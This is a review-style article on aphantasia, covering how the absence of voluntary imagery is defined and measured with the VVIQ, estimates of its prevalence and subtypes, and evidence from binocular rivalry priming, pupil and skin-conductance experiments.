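# Aphantasia and conscious life without voluntary sensory imagery

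## What is aphantasia, and how is it identified?

Aphantasia is the reported absence, or near absence, of voluntary visual imagery while awake. When most people try to picture a friend's face or a rising sun, they have an experience somewhat like seeing, though usually fainter. People with aphantasia report little or no such experience. They know what the friend looks like and can think about the face without picturing it. Between 1% and 4% of people report this, depending on the cutoff researchers use, and some are well into middle age before they learn that other people have visual imagery.

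Aphantasia has puzzled psychologists and philosophers because it seems to have so little effect. Researchers had long presumed that certain tasks require mental images, such as deciding whether two drawings show the same object rotated, or remembering the tilt of a striped patch for several seconds. People who report having no mental images do these things about as well as everyone else. Phillips, a philosopher who considers himself aphantasic, calls this the puzzle of aphantasia in *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025). Either the reports are mistaken in some way, or the tasks never required the kind of images these people say they lack.

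How aphantasia is defined and identified matters outside the psychology of imagery because some theorists tie consciousness to the ability to represent what is not happening. On their view, the brain has a generative model, which represents how hidden states of the world change and what sensory signals they produce. Simulation means running that model forward, or through an alternative past, to find out what would happen, such as whether a sofa would fit through the door if tipped on end. Counterfactual depth is how far, and for how many alternative actions, the model represents what would happen. If simulation consisted of mental images, people without them ought to plan badly and perhaps have a thinner conscious life as well. We can't judge whether that follows until we know what people with aphantasia lack and how this is established.

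### Kinds of imagery, kinds of aphantasia

The definition specifies "voluntary" imagery because imagery can also be involuntary. *Aphantasia* (Keogh, Pearson and Zeman, 2021) likens the two kinds to two ways of paying attention. A person can decide to look at a pen on the desk, or a knock at the door can grab their attention. Similarly, a person can picture a sunset in order to relax, or the smell of a perfume can bring a scene to mind involuntarily. Dreams and hallucinations are also involuntary, while the images that come with reading a novel are somewhere in between.

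Most definitions of aphantasia cover only deliberate, waking imagery, because many people with the condition report that they dream in pictures. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) reports the view of Krempel and Monzel, who see no solid evidence that involuntary imagery survives in aphantasia and would prefer a broader definition. The word originally referred to missing visual imagery, but many researchers now also apply it to missing imagery of sound, smell or touch. The visual meaning remains the safer default, since nearly all the measurements concern vision.

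Most people with aphantasia have the congenital form, meaning that they cannot remember ever having had imagery. It runs in families. In *Invisible variations*, Digard, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that siblings of people with no imagery at all were about thirteen times as likely as the general population to lack it too. Their respondents were volunteers, some of whom may have taken part because their families had already discussed the subject, so the true ratio could be lower. The acquired form follows brain injury, a medical procedure, emotional trauma or psychiatric illness. It is rarer but unusually valuable as evidence, because someone who has lost imagery can compare the present with the past.

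### From the breakfast table to a name

Francis Galton reported the first systematic survey of mental imagery in *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880). He told his correspondents to think of a definite object, such as that morning's breakfast table, and consider the picture in their mind's eye. He asked whether it was dim or bright, whether all the objects were well defined at once, and whether the colours of the china, toast and mustard were distinct and natural.

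Galton began with scientific friends, expecting accurate answers, but most of them protested that they had no idea what he meant and took "mental imagery" for a figure of speech. He compared them to a colour-blind man who has not yet discovered his defect. He then collected replies from 100 men and ranked them from most to least vivid. The man in last place wrote "My powers are zero", adding that he recollected the breakfast table but did not see it. Number 98 had no pictures either, yet remembered where on a page a word occurred and how the furniture looked in a room. Number 95 could not visualise at will, but remarkable scenes had sometimes come to him between sleeping and waking. He had also drawn people and places from memory weeks after seeing them, by trial and error on the paper. His letter already shows the gap between voluntary and involuntary imagery, and it leaves open how he could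 draw from memory without visualising.

Galton noticed that men with no mental pictures could still give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen, and could even become painters of Royal Academy rank. He guessed that other modes of conception, chiefly connected with the sense of movement, replaced the pictures. His better-known conclusion was that scientists as a class visualise feebly, although his cousin Charles Darwin could picture parts of his own breakfast table as distinctly as if he had photographs before him. Galton admitted that his respondents were not a random sample and that some men who said they could not visualise had not sent replies. Later researchers challenged the claim about scientists, as Keogh and colleagues note.

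Interest then lapsed for most of a century. Behaviourist psychologists saw no use in studying mental images, and John Watson dismissed talk of them as "sheer bunk". When research on imagery revived in the 1970s, researchers mainly argued about whether mental images have the format of pictures or of language. Few asked whether everyone had them. Blazhenkova and Pechenkova (2019) observe in *The Two Eyes of the Blind Mind* that scholars had assumed so since Aristotle.

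Modern research on aphantasia began in 2010, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described MX, a middle-aged man who had lost his imagery after a medical procedure. MX could accurately answer questions that most people answer with the help of a mental picture, such as whether grass or a pine tree is the darker green. Phillips points to signs of how he managed. When MX had to remember a spatial layout while doing something else, repeating "the" aloud hurt his performance and tapping out a pattern did not, as though he were holding the layout in words. Tapping is usually the more disruptive of the two. But MX cannot have relied on words alone. When Zhao and colleagues had him mentally rotate letters in 2022, his accuracy and pattern of response times matched those of other people, as did an electrical signal over the parietal cortex that normally accompanies mental rotation.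 The signal did not appear when the letters were mirror-reversed, which may mean that he switched methods. His lack of imagery therefore did not show which method he used.

After the magazine *Discover* ran a piece about MX, 21 people contacted Zeman to say that they recognised themselves in it, except that they had never been able to visualise. As Zeman recounts in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (2024), he and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015 by adding the negative prefix "a" to *phantasia*, Aristotle's term for the mind's eye. About 17,000 members of the public have since contacted his laboratory. Some described the opposite extreme, images as vivid as real seeing, which the group named hyperphantasia.

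### The questionnaire and its cut-offs

Almost every aphantasia study since 2015 has selected its participants with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. It derives from George Betts's 1909 list of 150 questions about imagery in all the senses. Peter Sheehan cut the list to 35 items in 1967, and Marks used four of them in his questionnaire, which covers only visual imagery. Respondents picture four scenes and rate their image of four details in each (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026, *The diversity of consciousness*).

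| Scene | Details to rate |
|---|---|
| A relative or friend | Outline of face and body; typical poses of the head; way of walking; colours of familiar clothes |
| A rising sun | Sun above the horizon in a hazy sky; sky clearing to blue; a storm with lightning; a rainbow |
| A familiar shop | The front from across the road; the window display; the door; being served at the counter |
| A landscape with trees, mountains and a lake | The contours of the land; the trees; the lake; wind on the trees and the water |

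The lowest rating, 1, means the respondent has no image at all and only "knows" that he or she is thinking of the object. A rating of 2 means an image that is vague and dim, 3 moderately clear and vivid, 4 clear and reasonably vivid, and 5 perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision. The sixteen ratings add up to a score between 16 and 80, and large samples average 55 to 60. Marks originally numbered the answers in the opposite direction, so in some older papers a low score means vivid imagery.

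Researchers have never agreed on how low a score must be to count as aphantasia. Some accept only 16, while Zeman's group has used a cutoff of 23, others 25, and many 32. The 2015 study's "minimal imagery" group ranged from 17 to 30. Keogh and Pearson later raised the upper limit to 32 to include one participant who identified as aphantasic and had that score.

The choice of cut-off matters because different sets of answers can produce the same total. Someone who rates every image vague and dim scores 32 (16 × 2). So does someone with moderately clear and vivid images on eight items and none on the other eight (8 × 3 + 8 × 1), or someone who sees the familiar shop as vividly as in life but draws a blank on the other three scenes (4 × 5 + 12 × 1). Siena and Simons, who study memory in aphantasia, wrote in 2024 that a cut-off of 32 corresponds to very weak imagery on all the items, and Phillips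 corrects them with an example of this sort. Stricter cut-offs allow less variation, but a 5, a 4 and fourteen 1s still total 23, and only a cut-off of 16 requires a 1 on every item.

Grouping everyone below a high cutoff can hide real differences. In one set of tests that Phillips reviews, people who scored 16 were slower at mental rotation than people with typical imagery, but this difference did not appear in the wider group with scores up to 25.

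### How many people have it

Estimates of prevalence depend on the score used as the threshold for aphantasia. With a threshold of 16, they are close to 1%. Digard and colleagues compile figures of 0.7% among 1,288 people in a community biobank and 0.9% in an international sample of 9,063. Raising the threshold to 23 increases the biobank figure to roughly 3%, and raising it to 32 increases the international figure to about 4%.

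*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* lists some results well outside this range. In a large Japanese sample, only 0.07% scored 16, a tenth of the usual share, although 3.6% scored between 17 and 32, which is similar to findings elsewhere. It is hard to think of a biological reason why a country would have the usual number of people with faint imagery but almost nobody with none. Japanese respondents may avoid the end of a scale, or the translated wording of the lowest answer may be harder to accept. The highest figure, 8.9%, came from asking a general adult sample directly whether they had aphantasia. The share fell to 1.5% when the researchers also required a low VVIQ score, because most of those who identified as aphantasic reported a fair amount of imagery when rating individual items.

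### One condition or several

A score of 16 does not measure imagery in the other senses. In *Multisensory subtypes of aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and Pearson (2024) examined ratings of imagery in seven senses from two samples of people with aphantasia, of 964 and 1,148 people. About 30% lacked only visual imagery. About 24% had the lowest possible scores in every sense, including bodily sensation and movement. Most of the rest had weak imagery in the senses where these groups had none. A few small groups had more unusual profiles, such as the roughly 4% who had auditory imagery and little else.

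Other surveys put the purely visual group nearer 10%, as Monzel and colleagues do. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Respondents asked whether imagery is faint in all, some or none of the other senses will report a single weak one, and *Multimodal Mental Imagery Profiles and the Prevalence of Aphantasia and Hyperphantasia* found that the general population lacks imagery of smell and taste often, and far more often than imagery of sound. Dawes and his co-authors grouped people by their whole profile of ratings, so weak smell imagery would count for less.

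Visual imagery may itself need to be divided. Psychologists distinguish visual-object imagery, imagery of how things look (colour, brightness, texture, visual detail), from spatial imagery, which is abstract or schematic imagery of location, layout, shape and movement and need not be visual. The Object-Spatial Imagery Questionnaire (OSIQ), which Blajenkova, Kozhevnikov and Motes published in 2006, measures the two separately, with fifteen items for each. One object item is "My images are very colourful and bright", and one spatial item concerns whether the respondent can easily imagine and rotate three-dimensional figures. The scores are somewhat related to ability. In the original study, people with high spatial scores did better at mental rotation and paper folding, while those with high object scores did better at recognising degraded pictures and somewhat worse at paper folding.

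Blazhenkova and Pechenkova used this distinction to propose that there are two aphantasias, one for each kind of imagery. Palermo, Boccia and colleagues (2022) tested for both in *Congenital lack and extraordinary ability in object and spatial imagery*. According to Phillips, 3.1% of their 434 respondents lacked object imagery, 3.5% lacked spatial imagery, and one person lacked both. Palermo and colleagues linked the object deficit to trouble recognising faces, the spatial deficit to trouble imagining layouts, and each of them to a poor sense of direction. The VVIQ, which measures how vividly people picture things such as rainbows and shop windows, would miss most people with spatial aphantasia. People who score low on the VVIQ usually rate their spatial imagery at least as high as other people do, though a few studies have found both kinds reduced. This pattern is the basis for the proposal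 that spared spatial imagery explains their good performance.

Digard and colleagues ran the largest search for subtypes so far. From 6,436 volunteers, they selected 3,883 who scored 23 or less and had answered questions on eight features, including imagery in the other senses, memory for their own past, dreams, navigation and face recognition. They then fitted statistical models that sort people into hidden classes by their pattern of answers, and the best model had three classes. People with "global aphantasia" lack imagery in most or all senses but report few other difficulties. People with "non-global aphantasia" have imagery in some senses and often dream in pictures. People with "aphantasia +" lack imagery and also have poor memory for personal events, poor navigation and trouble recognising faces.

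The finding that difficulties with memory, navigation and faces tend to occur together in a minority, rather than being spread thinly over everyone, is useful if it holds up. It is less clear whether the three classes are natural kinds. The model could place only 63% of respondents in a single class with confidence. The researchers then found large differences between the classes, but mostly in the features that had defined them, so these differences confirm little. All of those features were self-reported, often as a choice between "good", "poor" and "unsure". It does seem robust that the classes barely differ on the standard questionnaire, the VVIQ, where their average scores were 16.3, 17.0 and 17.0. Phillips suggests treating "aphantasia" like "agnosia", which neurologists use for a whole family of failures to recognise things.

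### Can people report their own imagery?

Galton could rank a hundred replies about mental imagery without a unit of measurement, but no one can directly compare two people's images. Geir Kaufmann raised a similar objection to the VVIQ in 1981, arguing that respondents have no objective frame of reference, so people with similar experiences may give very different ratings. Respondents also don't know what is normal. In one survey, students guessed that about a third of the population has aphantasia and half has hyperphantasia. Monzel and colleagues agree that people cannot reliably judge their imagery against anyone else's, but hold that people who have none can tell. They therefore favour a single screening question, about picturing a well-known place, to separate people with imagery from people without, and they advise against using it to grade how good people's imagery is.

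Vividness is also an odd basis for a whole scale, since it leaves out colour, sharpness and depth, which any description of a person's eyesight would include. Sulfaro (2024) complains that researchers seldom define the term, which limits what the ratings can explain. Schwarzkopf (2024) argues that images differ in mode as well as in strength. "Projectors" experience an image as laid over the scene in front of them. "Associators" do not see anything in that sense, yet may have a clear visual representation of a face, which they place outside their field of view or even behind the head. An associator might read "as vivid as normal vision", decide that this never happens to them, and tick 1.

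Caution could have a similar effect. In perception experiments, people often deny having seen something faint or degraded because they set a high bar for saying yes, and Phillips expects the same of faint mental images. He points out that in 2020 Zeman's group asked people with aphantasia whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery. Of those who had scored 16 on the VVIQ, which is supposed to mean no imagery at all, 30% said they did and nearly 10% were unsure. A clear majority of those who had scored 17 to 23 said they did. These answers count against equating a score of 16 with a complete lack of imagery. They are less of a problem for the definition of aphantasia, because a flash that comes unbidden is not voluntary imagery, and the VVIQ concerns images that people try to form.

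*Behind a dark curtain* (Digard, Schul and Zeman, 2026) reports first-hand accounts from 52 people with aphantasia who had written to the researchers unprompted. Most had thought "the mind's eye" was a metaphor until they learned otherwise. When asked how they do things that others do with mental pictures, they tended to answer that they just know. Several described something close to an image, such as a whole scene that appears for a split second before a mask comes down, or a picture that feels present but hidden behind a curtain. These experiences vary in how long the image lasts, how sharp it is and whether the person can summon it, and a single vividness score does not distinguish between these features. The respondents were interested enough in their own minds to write long letters about them, so they are hardly typical.

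Some of the letter-writers themselves raised the most radical doubt, that everyone may have much the same inner life and "visualisers" and "non-visualisers" merely describe it in different words. One correspondent was convinced that many people who claim to visualise something are only thinking about it. If so, Galton's scientist who could speak of a "mental image" only as a figure of speech might have had the same experience as the neighbour who called hers bright and full of colour.

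Phillips replies from his own case, which is a common one. He imagines sounds well and would rate them fairly highly on a questionnaire, but he finds nothing comparable when he tries to picture something. If he were merely reluctant to use words like "image" and "vivid", he should be reluctant to use them about sounds too, and it would be arbitrary to suppose that this quirk affects only one sense. The reply relies only on the contrast between having something and having nothing, so Sulfaro's warning against comparing vividness across the senses does not undercut it. People who dream in pictures can also compare their dreams with what happens when they try to picture something while awake, and patients like MX can draw on their memory of what picturing used to be like. When such patients change from saying "I see it" to "I don't", they presumably haven't just changed how they use the words.

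The argument does not help with the roughly one quarter of people with aphantasia who report no imagery in any sense, unless they dream visually or once had imagery and lost it. Reports about sound can also mislead. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes an experiment in which people with aphantasia did as well as others on an auditory imagery task, although most of them had rated their auditory imagery as poor. The argument also shows at most that something is missing from these people's visual experience. They could still have a very faint image, or one that functions without being experienced. Researchers have looked for such images using measures such as pupil size, which do not depend on people rating their own imagery.

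## Do priming and bodily measures confirm the reports?

A mental image should affect the person who forms it in ways that researchers can measure without relying on the person's description. If imagining works like a weak form of seeing, imagining red stripes should influence what someone sees a moment later, and imagining a bright shape should make their pupils shrink slightly. Picturing something dangerous should also make their skin sweat. People without mental images should show none of these effects.

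### Imagining a pattern before binocular rivalry

Binocular rivalry occurs when the two eyes receive pictures too different for the brain to merge. If one eye sees red horizontal stripes and the other sees green vertical ones, most people see one pattern for a second or so, then the other, with an occasional patchwork of the two. If the display lasts less than a second, there is usually time for only one pattern to become dominant. Experimenters first adjust the patterns so that the person's stronger eye gives neither one an advantage. In 2008 the psychologist Joel Pearson and two colleagues reported that people who had just imagined one of the patterns were more likely to see that one first, an effect called rivalry priming.

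A trial takes less than ten seconds. The participant wears glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye receives only one of the patterns. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022) used a typical version in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*. A letter appears for three quarters of a second, R for the red pattern or G for the green one, and the participant imagines that pattern for six seconds. Some experimenters then ask how vivid the image was. Next, both patterns appear for three quarters of a second, and the participant presses one key if red was dominant, another if green was, and a third for a mixture.

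The priming score is the percentage of trials on which the dominant pattern was the one the person had imagined, excluding trials on which they saw a mixture. Someone who sees the imagined pattern on 48 of 80 trials without mixtures scores 60%. The cue varies unpredictably, so a person whose imagining has no effect should score about 50%.

A participant could also reach 60% by pressing the key for the imagined colour whenever in doubt. To detect this, experimenters include mock trials, usually about one in eight, which involve no rivalry and so have a correct answer. Kay and colleagues used a pattern that was half red and half green, which participants should call mixed. Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, used a single colour, and their 111 participants showed no tendency to report the colour they had imagined. They acknowledge that this does not rule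 out the bias, because someone who correctly reports a plain red pattern may still favour the imagined colour when the display is ambiguous.

Keogh and Pearson ran a better check, which Nanay (2021) recounts in *Unconscious mental imagery*. They repeated the task with a glowing yellow background during the imagining period, and this weakened priming in people with ordinary imagery. Light entering the eyes could plausibly disrupt a faint visual image, but it is hard to see why it would make people less inclined to press a favoured key. The background made no difference to people with aphantasia, who showed hardly any priming even without it.

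### How far apart the groups are

In *The blind mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2018) ran that experiment with fifteen people who identified as aphantasic to find out whether such people lack images or merely fail to notice them. The participants showed almost no priming, although they rated their spatial imagery above average. Keogh and Pearson favoured a lack of images, since an unnoticed image might still influence rivalry. In *Revisiting the blind mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2024) extended the work to more than fifty people with aphantasia and reached the same conclusion.

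Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues in Bonn obtained a similar result in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024). They tested about thirty people, roughly half of them with aphantasia. Those with ordinary imagery saw the imagined pattern on 61.3% of trials, and those with aphantasia on 52.6%, which did not differ reliably from chance. The gap is 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

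The two groups still overlapped a good deal. Scores among people with ordinary imagery had a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points. If those scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of these people scored below the aphantasic average. The same two groups were more than seven standard deviations apart on the VVIQ, largely because researchers choose participants for how they describe their imagery.

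Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, again found less priming in 30 people with aphantasia than in 75 without it. They made this comparison only to check that the groups differed in imagery, as part of an experiment on fear discussed below. *Why indecisive trials matter* uses data from the same project, so it is not a further replication, but it adds a detail about how the task works.

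When one rivalry display follows another, people tend to see the same pattern again. Imagining the other pattern between displays disrupts this tendency. People with aphantasia saw the same pattern as on the previous trial 83% of the time, compared with 76% for other people. The difference fits the idea that nothing visual happens between displays in aphantasia, but it could also arise if people with aphantasia made no effort to imagine the pattern.

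### Do people with more vivid images show more priming?

If rivalry priming measures the strength of an image, people who report vivid imagery should show more priming than people who report faint imagery. Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations*, tested this without relying on participants to report which pattern was dominant. They hid a small probe in one of the rival patterns and measured how well people detected it. Imagining a pattern made people better at finding a probe in that pattern. The size of this benefit did not correlate with how vivid different people said their images were, but within each person it was larger on trials when the image had seemed more vivid than usual.

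Monzel, Scholz and colleagues reply that Bouyer's sample included no one with aphantasia, since everyone scored above roughly 40 on the VVIQ. They also pooled the earlier studies that Bouyer's group had reviewed, which used the ordinary priming score, and found a correlation of 0.29 between priming and self-reported imagery. At that level, reported imagery accounts for about 8% of the variation in priming. The correlation fell to 0.23 when they left out the most influential study.

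Their own data lead to a conclusion close to Bouyer's. Average scores on the rivalry task differed between people with aphantasia and everyone else. Within the aphantasic group, scores had no detectable relation to the VVIQ, and among the others the relation was weak and just short of statistical significance. The task seems to distinguish roughly between having and lacking imagery, but to be much less sensitive to the finer differences that the VVIQ tries to measure.

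Dijkstra, Hinne and colleagues (2019) found a more serious obstacle in *Between-subject variability in the influence of mental imagery on conscious perception*. They replicated the priming effect for the group as a whole, but when they modelled each participant separately, the results varied widely. Many people tended to see the pattern they had imagined, almost as many tended to see the other one, and another large share showed no effect. Looking at a real pattern can also make the opposite one dominant afterwards, because the visual system adapts to it. A reversal pulls the priming score below 50%, so a person with strong imagery could appear to have none, and a group average would hide this.

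### Reading rivalry from the eyes

In *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues (2025) used eye movements instead of key presses to tell which of two patterns a person saw. They showed each eye a striped pattern, with the two patterns drifting in opposite directions. A person's eyes involuntarily follow the direction that is currently dominant and then flick back, as they do when someone watches trees from a train.

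Each trial began with two seconds of stripes moving in the same direction in both eyes. For the next five seconds, participants in one block imagined the movement as a picture or video. In another block, they thought about its direction without picturing it, silently repeating "right, right, right" or the equivalent. In a third block, they kept watching the stripes. Rivalry followed, and the researchers calculated how often the eyes followed the cued direction in the first second and a half of clear perception, where 50% means no effect.

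| Group, by VVIQ score | After imagining the movement | After repeating the direction | After watching the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 48 (22 people) | 49% | 57% | 40% |
| 48 to 74 (53 people) | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| 75 or more (14 people) | 66% | 60% | 35% |

Watching real movement made people more likely to see the opposite direction, which is the adaptation effect. Imagining the movement primed the two groups whose imagery was more vivid but had no effect on the low group. Repeating the direction primed all three groups, though in the low group the effect was modest (0.42 standard deviations) and had weak statistical support. It was still reliably larger than the effect of imagining in that group. Reported vividness correlated with priming after imagining (0.38) but not reliably with priming after repeating (0.17).

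Only 4 of the 22 people in the low group scored 19 or less, the range Welker and colleagues count as aphantasia. The rest reported faint or moderate images. The experiment therefore shows that deliberately trying to imagine something has little effect on people with weak imagery, and suggests the same for people with none.

Because repeating a word can cause priming, a score above chance in other rivalry experiments does not prove that someone formed an image. They might have achieved it by thinking "red". It is unclear why people with aphantasia don't score above chance this way in the colour task. They may spend the six seconds trying and failing to visualise, or words may have less influence on how people see stationary coloured stripes than moving ones. Someone who has been repeating "right" may also be readier to follow a pattern moving to the right with their eyes. Welker and colleagues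 argue that only real visual movement can drive this kind of eye movement, but when both directions are on the screen, a slight readiness to follow one might still affect which one the eyes follow.

Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *Attention driven phantom vision*, found that attending to a visual feature had its usual effect on rivalry in people with aphantasia. An attentional template, a representation of what one is looking for, held in mind before it appears, had no effect. Since attention to a feature does influence their rivalry, the absence of imagery priming is unlikely to mean that it is unusually rigid.

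The laboratory behind the eye-movement method has since repeated the imagery condition with a larger sample of 108 people (Verebélyi, Welker and colleagues, 2026, *Mental imagery modulates bistable perception in a modality-specific manner*). After imagining leftward movement, people first saw leftward movement on 54% of trials. The figure for rightward movement was 58%. The effects were small, but they again correlated with reported visual imagery (0.33), this time on a different questionnaire. The quarter of participants with the lowest ratings showed clearly less priming than the quarter with the highest.

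The same experimenters tried to build an equivalent test for hearing. They played alternating high and low tones that listeners can hear either as one galloping melody or as two separate streams. Hearing one of the tones beforehand made people more likely to hear two streams, but imagining it made no difference. So there is still no auditory version of the rivalry priming test for people who report no imagery of sound.

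### Priming without a request to imagine

All these tasks tell people to form an image. Someone who knows they have aphantasia may expect to fail and hardly try, and their score would then reflect that expectation. To avoid this problem, Purkart, Delem and colleagues devised a task that never mentions imagery, described in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?* (2025). They tested 89 people with aphantasia and 62 others online.

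Participants first learned to associate colours with directions by viewing red horizontal stripes and blue vertical stripes fifty times each, naming the colour each time. Later, a red or blue circle flashed for 150 milliseconds, followed by stripes, and they had to say as fast as possible whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. If a red circle automatically brings back an image of red horizontal stripes, people should respond faster when horizontal stripes follow. In half of the trials the stripes were black, so that a colour match could not explain faster responses.

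People with ordinary imagery were about 30 milliseconds faster when the stripes fitted the circle. People with aphantasia were 2 milliseconds faster, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect. The two groups were equally accurate and about equally fast overall. When Purkart and colleagues then explicitly told participants to imagine the stripes, the results were similar, with a benefit of about 30 milliseconds for people with ordinary imagery and 5 for people with aphantasia.

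They also separated the 46 participants who scored 16 on the VVIQ from the 37 who scored between 17 and 32. On the task that never mentioned imagery, the group at 16 showed no benefit. The other group showed a benefit of about 10 milliseconds, but this estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the benefit is real. Knowing that would help in deciding where to set the cut-off.

The task deals well with the worry about effort, because nobody had to attempt anything they believed impossible. It is less certain that the 30-millisecond speedup comes from an image. After a hundred trials, people may have learned that red goes with horizontal and answered faster without forming an image. But it is not obvious why people with aphantasia did not benefit from the same knowledge. However, the benefits on the first and second tasks did not correlate, which is hard to explain if both measure how readily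 a person forms images. The correlation between the VVIQ and the benefit was 0.21 on the first task and close to zero on the second.

### Pupils and imagined brightness

Rivalry and the Lyon task concern colour and the direction of stripes, whereas the pupils allow a test of brightness. They shrink in bright light and widen in the dark, and people can't easily control them. They also respond a little to brightness that exists only in the mind, such as when someone reads words that suggest light.

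Kay and colleagues measured this in 42 psychology students and 18 people with aphantasia. On each trial, participants looked at one or four triangles for five seconds. The triangles were white or light grey on some trials and black or dark grey on others. The screen then went black for eight seconds so that any after-image could fade. Finally, two beeps signalled participants to imagine the triangles they had just seen while the screen was a uniform grey, so the light reaching the eye was the same whatever they imagined.

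The students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The pupils of people with aphantasia showed no such difference, although they reacted normally to triangles on the screen. The evidence that imagining the triangles had no effect in the aphantasic group was moderate, about three times as strong as the evidence that it had one. The evidence that the two groups differed was overwhelming.

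Pupils also widen with mental effort, and the aphantasic participants' pupils, like the students', were wider when they had four triangles to think about than when they had one. Kay and colleagues take this as a sign that the aphantasic participants were engaged in the task. It shows that they were keeping something in mind and that four things took more effort than one, but not that they were trying to see the triangles. They might have been rehearsing "four, pointing left, dark", which would take effort without involving an image. Kay and colleagues admit that they cannot fully exclude a lack of engagement, and they did not ask participants afterwards which triangles they had been thinking of.

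The sample has other limits. The aphantasic participants had approached the laboratory themselves, and their average age was 36, compared with 20 for the students. Pupils become less responsive with age, but the two groups' pupils responded alike to real triangles, and the difference in their response to imagined brightness remained after a statistical correction for age. Everyone in the aphantasic group also had to score below 65% on rivalry priming and below 32 on the VVIQ. The pupil result therefore describes people already selected for weak imagery on two other tests, and it might be less clear-cut in people who merely report having none.

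Among the students, pupil responses correlated with rivalry priming at 0.62 for single triangles and 0.46 for sets of four. This is the best evidence that the two tasks measure something in common, since one depends on a key press and the other on a reflex. Neither the students' VVIQ scores nor their average vividness ratings predicted the size of their pupil response, but within students the response was larger on trials they rated as more vivid. Bouyer's group found the same pattern with hidden probes. *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling* (2026) also reports that pupil size followed changes in vividness from trial to trial but hardly differed between people who described their imagery as strong and those who described it as weak.

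People thus seem able to tell when one of their own images is better than the last, even if they cannot reliably rank their images against other people's. This is some reason to trust introspection. Someone who reports having no image does not need to rank anything, but still has to know what would count as an image.

### Frightening stories and learned fear

Skin conductance is a measure of emotional arousal, because frightened people sweat slightly and the sweat makes their skin conduct electricity better. Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, recorded it while people read frightening stories in a darkened room. There were 22 participants with aphantasia and 24 with imagery, according to mivision, an eye-care magazine. Skin conductance rose as the story went on in people with imagery but stayed flat in people with aphantasia.

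The researchers also showed both groups frightening pictures, and this time their responses did not differ, so the flat line was not a sign that people with aphantasia are hard to frighten or sweat little. Pearson, quoted in Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare*, called the result by far the biggest difference his laboratory had found between people with aphantasia and everyone else. He and his colleagues concluded that imagery links thoughts to emotions and makes them more intense.

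The registered report by Monzel and Agren's team gives reason to limit that conclusion. Participants first saw pictures of a Christmas bauble and a banana box, ten times each, and one of the two always came with an unpleasant electric shock to the arm. An hour later, with no shocks, a recorded voice told them to imagine one object or the other. Thirty people with aphantasia and 44 controls did so with their eyes closed. Another 31 people with ordinary imagery did so while staring at a bright white screen, which was supposed to disrupt their images and so imitate aphantasia.

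People in all three groups sweated more when they imagined the object that had been paired with shocks than when they imagined the safe one. This difference faded in all three groups over repeated trials without shocks. People with aphantasia produced a measurable skin response on about two thirds of the trials with the shock-paired object. The statistical evidence favoured no difference between the groups by a factor of five to nine, depending on the comparison.

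The researchers had planned to analyse only people who had clearly learned the fear and followed the instructions closely. Too few people met these conditions, including only 16 of the 30 with aphantasia, so the researchers analysed everyone. A separate analysis of the stricter sample is not entirely reassuring because the numbers are so small. However, each group showed a skin response to the dangerous object, so the lack of a difference between groups cannot be explained simply by a lack of response.

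This result and the one from the story experiment can both be right, because the participants were in different situations. Those in Bonn had recently received real shocks from the electrodes on their arms, and the experimenters had told them that more might follow. Knowing that the voice had named the dangerous object was enough to make them expect one. Readers of a frightening story know they are in no danger, so imagery may matter more in making the events feel real. Skin conductance alone is therefore weak evidence about imagery, since it measures how strongly a thought arouses someone, whether or not the thought comes with a picture. Before treating a flat response to stories as a mark of aphantasia, researchers would want other laboratories to repeat the story result, and would want to know whether the participants with aphantasia found the stories as absorbing as the others did.

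### From a group to one person

Laboratory tests cannot currently establish whether a particular person has aphantasia. Monzel, Scholz and colleagues regard rivalry as the most promising measure available, but they say that its relation to the VVIQ is too weak to classify an individual.

Chance causes part of the difficulty. Most participants completed 32 rivalry trials. If imagining had no effect and each trial were a coin toss, about one person in nine would still match on 20 or more and score at least 62.5%, which is above the average for people with ordinary imagery in Monzel and Leelaarporn's experiment. Kay and colleagues used 84 trials, which makes such chance scores rare, but more trials do not help with people whose imagery pushes rivalry the wrong way. Scores can also change over a short time. When Welker and colleagues retested 48 people after a ten-minute break, the correlation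 between the two sessions was only 0.46 for priming by imagery, compared with 0.71 for priming by repetition.

The pupil test separates individuals somewhat better, though still not well. With single triangles, 11 of the 18 people with aphantasia showed no response in the expected direction, and neither did 4 of the 42 students. The test would produce many false positives in the general population, where aphantasia is rare. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 people score 32 or less on the VVIQ. The test would pick out about 24 of them, along with about 91 people who have ordinary imagery, so only about one in five of those it picked out would have aphantasia.

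Combining measures could reduce such errors, provided that researchers do not use one measure to choose participants for the others. They would need to recruit people based on their reports alone, give everyone the rivalry and pupil tasks, and include people whose reports and scores disagree. Those people are the most informative, because someone who reports no image but shows strong priming may be misdescribing an ordinary image, thinking in words that happen to bias rivalry, or forming an image without experiencing it.

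## Do people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them?

People with aphantasia do well on many tasks that seem to require a mental picture. Perhaps they form the picture and use it without experiencing it. The philosopher Bence Nanay proposed this in *Unconscious mental imagery*, and it is now the main rival to the view that they form no picture and do the tasks some other way.

Whether a mental image can be unconscious depends on how the term is defined. Psychologists have traditionally defined a mental image as an experience, so an image that nobody experiences would be a contradiction. Nanay defines it as a perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger, which leaves open whether the person is aware of it. He points out that most experiments on imagery, including the most famous ones, never took participants' experience into account. He claims only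 that at least some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery.

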